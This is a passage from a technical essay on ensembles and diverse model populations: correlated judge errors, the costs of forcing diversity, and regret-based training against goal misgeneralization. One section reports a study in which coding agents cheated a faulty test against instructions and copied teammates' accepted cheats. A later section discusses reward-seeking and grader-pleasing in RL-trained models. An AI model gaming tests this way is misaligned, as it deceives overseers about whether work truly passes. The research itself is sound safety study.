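Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on four-option questions. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

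In a comparison of 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of this increase. A preliminary analysis also suggests that an unusual architecture may not be enough to make a model's mistakes different from those of other models.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-size formula to nine judges from seven companies. On three of the benchmarks, the correct answer was the majority label from 100 human annotators. The last column gives the accuracy the panel would have if its members had the same individual error rates but voted independently.

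| Benchmark | Effective size | Panel vote (%) | Best judge (%) | Independent votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2.2 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 2.4 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI (which explanation is more plausible?) | 2.5 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench (which response is better?) | 2.0 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

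All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 MultiNLI questions. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because a user without labels wouldn't know which judge is best. Debatable answers don't explain the result. People disagree on many of the questions, so the "correct" answer was sometimes debatable, but the effective size was still only 2.7 on questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

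### Can forced differences reduce the overlap?

Developers could make the members differ more, for instance by giving them different data and pretraining. Under the formula, this would help in principle. Kohli calculates that reducing the correlation among the nine judges from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise their effective size from 2.2 to 3.5.

Ordinary differences between companies achieve much less. In Kohli's panel, the correlation averaged about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different ones. For nine judges, those correlations give effective sizes of 2.0 and 2.2. The three most similar pairs all came from different companies.

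However, these companies did not try to make their models' mistakes different, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from doing so. Rubinstein and colleagues had more encouraging results on ImageNet-A, where going from 5 to 50 models raised accuracy with their diversity objective but not with different seeds alone. The formula predicts this pattern if the objective reduced the correlation between errors, since extra members add little when the correlation is high.

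Forcing members to differ can also make them less accurate, as Abe and colleagues found with large networks. If each member has error variance σ², lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.6 to 0.2 reduces the error variance of a five-member average from 0.68σ² to 0.36σ². But if forcing the differences also doubles each member's error variance, the average's error variance is 0.72σ², slightly worse than before.

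Training ensemble members on different data helps only if the data's flaws differ too. Averaging two reward models can cancel a length bias if one was trained on human preferences that favor long answers and the other on preferences that favor short ones, but not if both sets favor long answers. Eisenstein and colleagues varied only the seed in pretraining and drew the text for every run from the same collection, so they did not test whether using different data reduces shared errors.

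A developer can't tell from disagreement alone whether forcing members to differ has reduced the errors they share. Disagreement rises when members make more errors of their own, even if the shared errors stay the same. Measuring how correlated their errors are requires correct answers for at least a sample of inputs.

### Errors that spread through contact

The members share the errors discussed so far even though they never see each other's work. AI agents often work in teams and can read what the others have done, so mistakes can also spread from one agent to another.

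*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions prohibited.

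When working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If five independent agents each had a 7% chance of cheating, all five would cheat less than once in 500,000 attempts. If four agents each had a 94% chance of copying an accepted cheat, all four would copy it 78% of the time.

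In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them in the record still cheated. The record showed them a method that passed the test, so the rejection mattered less than one might expect. The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. Most of this difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

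Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and one planted agent always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. But on a second problem, none of the agents in these networks cheated.

In one team experiment, warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, while 12 did after one warning and 2 did after two. But when the shared record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. A population that votes should therefore do so before its members see each other's answers, and developers should remove bad answers they find from the shared record instead of only marking them as rejected.

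Some models resisted better than others. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Including such a model in a team might produce the warnings that slow the spread, but Vaid did not test this, since the networks contained only copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. It remains unknown how often such cheating starts and spreads in deployed teams.

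## The cost of a diverse population

The last premise of the argument for diverse populations is that a developer has the resources to build and use one. The developer has to train or search for the candidates, obtain target data and labels, and have enough computation to run several models in use. The developer also has to accept any accuracy the candidates lose by differing. The least demanding methods take roughly twice the resources of ordinary training, but the candidates they produce share most of their weights.

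### Training compute

DivDis adds a batch of target images to every step of an ordinary training run. Lee and colleagues estimate that this roughly doubles the time and memory each step needs, and that smaller batches would reduce both. Extra heads add little compute because they are small compared with the backbone they share.

D-BAT trains a complete network for each candidate. Every network after the first processes two batches per step, which costs about 2 units in total. The frozen models must also process the target images. A pass that only computes answers takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so M models cost roughly

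1 + 2(M − 1) + M(M − 1)/6

| Candidates | DivDis | D-BAT | D-BAT with stored predictions | Pairs of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 2 | 3.3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | about 2 | 12.3 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | about 2, plus the heads | 507 | 99 | 1,225 |

The last term of the formula grows with the square of the population size. A developer can avoid most of this computation by running the frozen models once and storing their predictions, unless training crops or flips the images differently on each pass.

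When a method trains all members together and compares every pair, the number of comparisons also grows with the square of the population size. Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED) avoids this by applying its penalty to one random pair per batch, so each pair is penalized less often as the population grows. Over ten passes through ImageNet with batches of 256 images, each pair is penalized about 5,000 times with five models, but only about 41 times with 50. SED still benefited from having more members.

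The larger saving comes from training only the last two layers of each member. Rubinstein and colleagues report that each experiment took 2 to 12 hours on RTX 2080 Ti cards, consumer graphics hardware from 2018. That figure excludes the time spent pretraining the network whose other layers they froze, but a developer who can download such a network doesn't have to pretrain one.

Members that share frozen layers cannot recover a feature that those layers discard. If the layers represent the background clearly and the bird's shape poorly, the background will be easier for all 50 members to use. Training complete networks allows each member to learn other features, but members that start from the same pretrained weights may still have similar weaknesses.

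### Filling an archive

Quality-diversity search needs many more evaluations as the number of behavior dimensions grows. With ten bins per dimension, a grid has 100 cells for two dimensions and a million for six. Filling every cell takes at least one evaluation per cell, and usually far more because many solutions land in cells that are already full. If each new solution landed in a random cell, filling the grid would take about 520 evaluations for two dimensions and 14.4 million for six. At one second per evaluation on a single processor, that is about nine minutes compared with 167 days.

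Real searches can be slower, because an altered copy usually behaves like its parent and some cells are unreachable. In the Zelda experiment by Windsor and colleagues, MAP-Elites left almost the whole grid empty.

A variant called CVT-MAP-Elites fixes the number of cells in advance. It scatters many random points over the space of possible behaviors, groups them into, say, 1,000 clusters, and uses the center of each cluster to define a cell. Each solution goes into the cell with the nearest center. Adding a dimension no longer adds cells, but it makes each cell coarser. A thousand cells give about 32 divisions per dimension in a two-dimensional space, but only about three in a six-dimensional one. An agent that follows the intended rule may then share a cell with one that follows the shortcut, and the archive will discard one of them.

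Noisy results increase the compute needed. An archive keeps the solution with the highest recorded score in each cell, which favors lucky runs. Suppose 100 equally good solutions compete for a cell, and chance shifts each score by a typical 1 point (one standard deviation). The winner's score will overstate its quality by about 2.5 points on average. Averaging 25 runs per solution reduces this to 0.5 points but takes 25 times as much compute. Rerunning an elite only when a new solution competes for its cell takes less. Noise can also put a solution in the wrong cell, as when an agent that always runs right bumps into a moved coin by accident.

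### When differing costs accuracy

Abe and colleagues found that forcing diversity on labeled images hurt most ensembles of large networks but helped most ensembles of small ones. Of 134 ensembles of large networks, 61% did worse than an ordinary ensemble and another 29% showed no significant change. Of 86 ensembles of small networks, 73% improved. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% without a diversity term to 71.1% with a moderate one and 70.2% with a strong one.

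Confident networks can't differ much without raising the ensemble's loss. If three members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99 and one then drops to 0.60, the average falls to 0.86 and the ensemble's loss, −ln p, rises from 0.01 to 0.15. If all three start at 0.50, they can spread out to 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 without changing the average or the loss. Small networks are unsure more often, so they can differ on more inputs with little effect on the ensemble's loss.

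A diversity objective could avoid the loss if it made the members' predictions differ only on inputs they would otherwise get wrong. But Abe and colleagues point out that this would require a method that already detects errors. In their experiments, an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the images on which the objective greatly increased diversity. Large networks that predict numbers did benefit from diversity, since one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

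SED, published a year later, is a partial exception. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, and because it focuses on hard images, it comes closer to making the members differ only where they are wrong.

Developers can also get diversity without a penalty by combining different architectures. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,000 four-network ensembles from a pool of 304 networks. Among ensembles whose members were equally good, those with mixed architectures did slightly better than those with a single architecture. But the best ensembles used the strongest members, even though their predictions were very similar. The same was true on unfamiliar images.

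For a developer who wants average accuracy, this is a good reason to train a better model instead of a more varied population. It is a weaker reason when the concern is a hidden shortcut, because these experiments did not use a complete correlation, under which a stronger model may follow the shortcut more reliably. Abe and colleagues also note that earlier studies reported significant gains from diversity only for small networks or when the researchers had other training data, such as the target images used in disagreement training.

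### Target data, labels and use

DivDis needs only a handful of labels, whatever the size of the model. Finding unlabeled images that break the shortcut can take much more work than labeling. At a mix rate of 1%, a developer needs about 10,000 target images to get 100 on which the rules conflict. A batch of 64 will contain no such images 53% of the time, and the penalty then acts only on images that the candidates should label alike.

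If the developer keeps one candidate and discards the rest, running it takes no more computation than running an ordinary model. A vote among five separate networks takes five times as much, but sharing layers reduces this. If the separate layers account for a sixth of one model's computation, five members take about 1.7 times as much as one, and 50 members take about nine times as much.

Averaging the members' weights produces a single model that takes only as much compute to run as one member, but it removes the disagreement that could reveal a shortcut. It may also lower accuracy. When Rubinstein and colleagues combined 50 models trained with different settings, averaging the weights gave 36.4% accuracy on ImageNet-A, compared with 42.5% for averaging the predictions.

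Having people review disputed cases can cost more than the computation. If two classifiers disagree on 10% of a million images a day and each review takes ten seconds, the reviews take about 278 hours of labor a day.

### Training on situations that separate the goals

A developer could spend the same money on finding situations where the shortcut fails and training a single model on them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested this on agents in small mazes. In one task, a mouse earns a point for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so the shortcut is to go to that corner.

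Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. If the cheese is outside the corner in only 1% of levels, an agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. A training run that ends within 0.01 of the best possible return may therefore produce that agent.

The alternative is to minimize the largest *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. An adversary in the training algorithm selects levels where regret is large. If the agent ignores the cheese, these are the levels with the cheese away from the corner, where the agent can lose almost a full point each time. The researchers prove that any agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also gets within ε of the best possible return on every mix of levels available to the adversary. An agent that relies on the shortcut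 can't meet this bound if it does badly on any of those levels.

The experiments compared ordinary training with two practical versions of this idea. One keeps a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other, called ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the stored levels. The share of training levels that separate the two goals ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with additional tests at 0% and 100%.

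With ordinary training, agents followed the shortcut until the share of levels that separate it from the intended goal reached about 10% in two of the three tasks and 1% in the third. In the corner task, every regret-based method already worked at 1%. When ACCEL had the exact regret of each level, it worked at every nonzero share tested in all three tasks. At the lowest share, an ordinary run of 200 million steps would include only about 16 such levels.

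Exact regret is rarely available, because it requires knowing the best possible return. The researchers also used an estimate based on the highest return the agent had ever achieved on the level. The estimate failed in the third task, where the mouse collects keys to open chests and the shortcut is to collect too many keys. In the levels that distinguish this shortcut from the intended goal, chests are scarce and the agent seldom achieves a high return by chance, so the estimate understates the regret. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on this task.

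Each run took about 80 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 40 for ordinary training. In the key task, the times were 110 and 60 minutes. The main experiments used about 1,200 GPU hours. The compute per model roughly doubles, as with DivDis, but the method produces a single agent, so nobody has to choose between candidates.

This makes regret-based training the better use of the budget when its assumptions hold. These are that the developer can train in the unusual levels and has a correct reward there, and that some such levels exist or are easy to create. When none of the original levels separated the goals, ACCEL succeeded only if its alterations could produce levels that did, for instance by moving the cheese. Disagreement training needs only unlabeled examples from the conditions of use to separate the candidates.

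### A risk of more varied training

More varied training situations may also favor another shortcut objective. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

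If a million training episodes are split evenly among 10 environments, each gets 100,000. With 10,000 environments, each gets only 100. A habit that helps in only one environment then gets little reinforcement, while a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all million episodes. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety in environments lets reward-seeking dominate even when it is very unlikely at the start.

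Doing what the designers want also works across environments, as long as the reward matches their wishes. Variety alone therefore doesn't favor reward-seeking over the intended goal. The two lead to different behavior where the reward is wrong, and regret-based training cannot correct that error because it measures regret with the same reward.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 became more inclined to please its grader during training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model, but did not find it. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect, but the replication did not test whether variety makes the effect more likely.

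### Populations of very large models

For the largest models, training several complete networks is the hardest option to justify, because five pretraining runs cost about five times as much as one. But separate pretraining may also be the most useful source of diversity, as it was in the reward model ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues.

A population of almost any size is practical if its members are heads on a shared model. The 100 heads that Lee, Williams and colleagues added to a language model barely increased its size, and one pass through the model served all of them. Candidates that differ in their early layers each need their own pass, even if they change only a few weights.

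*Neural Thickets* (2026) suggests a way to find candidates of this second kind without the compute that gradient training requires. It reports that models specialized for different tasks are common among slightly altered versions of a pretrained model. Its method changes the weights at random, checks how well each version does on a task, and combines the predictions of the selected versions. The paper applies it to language and vision-language models. However, a task score can't separate a shortcut from the intended rule when both score perfectly. A developer would still need inputs on which the versions disagree, and all the versions start from the same pretrained model.

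Archives of large agents are practical only if the grid is small. If one run of an agent costs a dollar, the earlier estimates come to about $520 for 100 cells and $14.4 million for a million cells, not counting repeated runs to reduce noise. Searching for varied failures of a single finished model is more realistic, because it needs no further training and even a small grid can reveal where the model fails.
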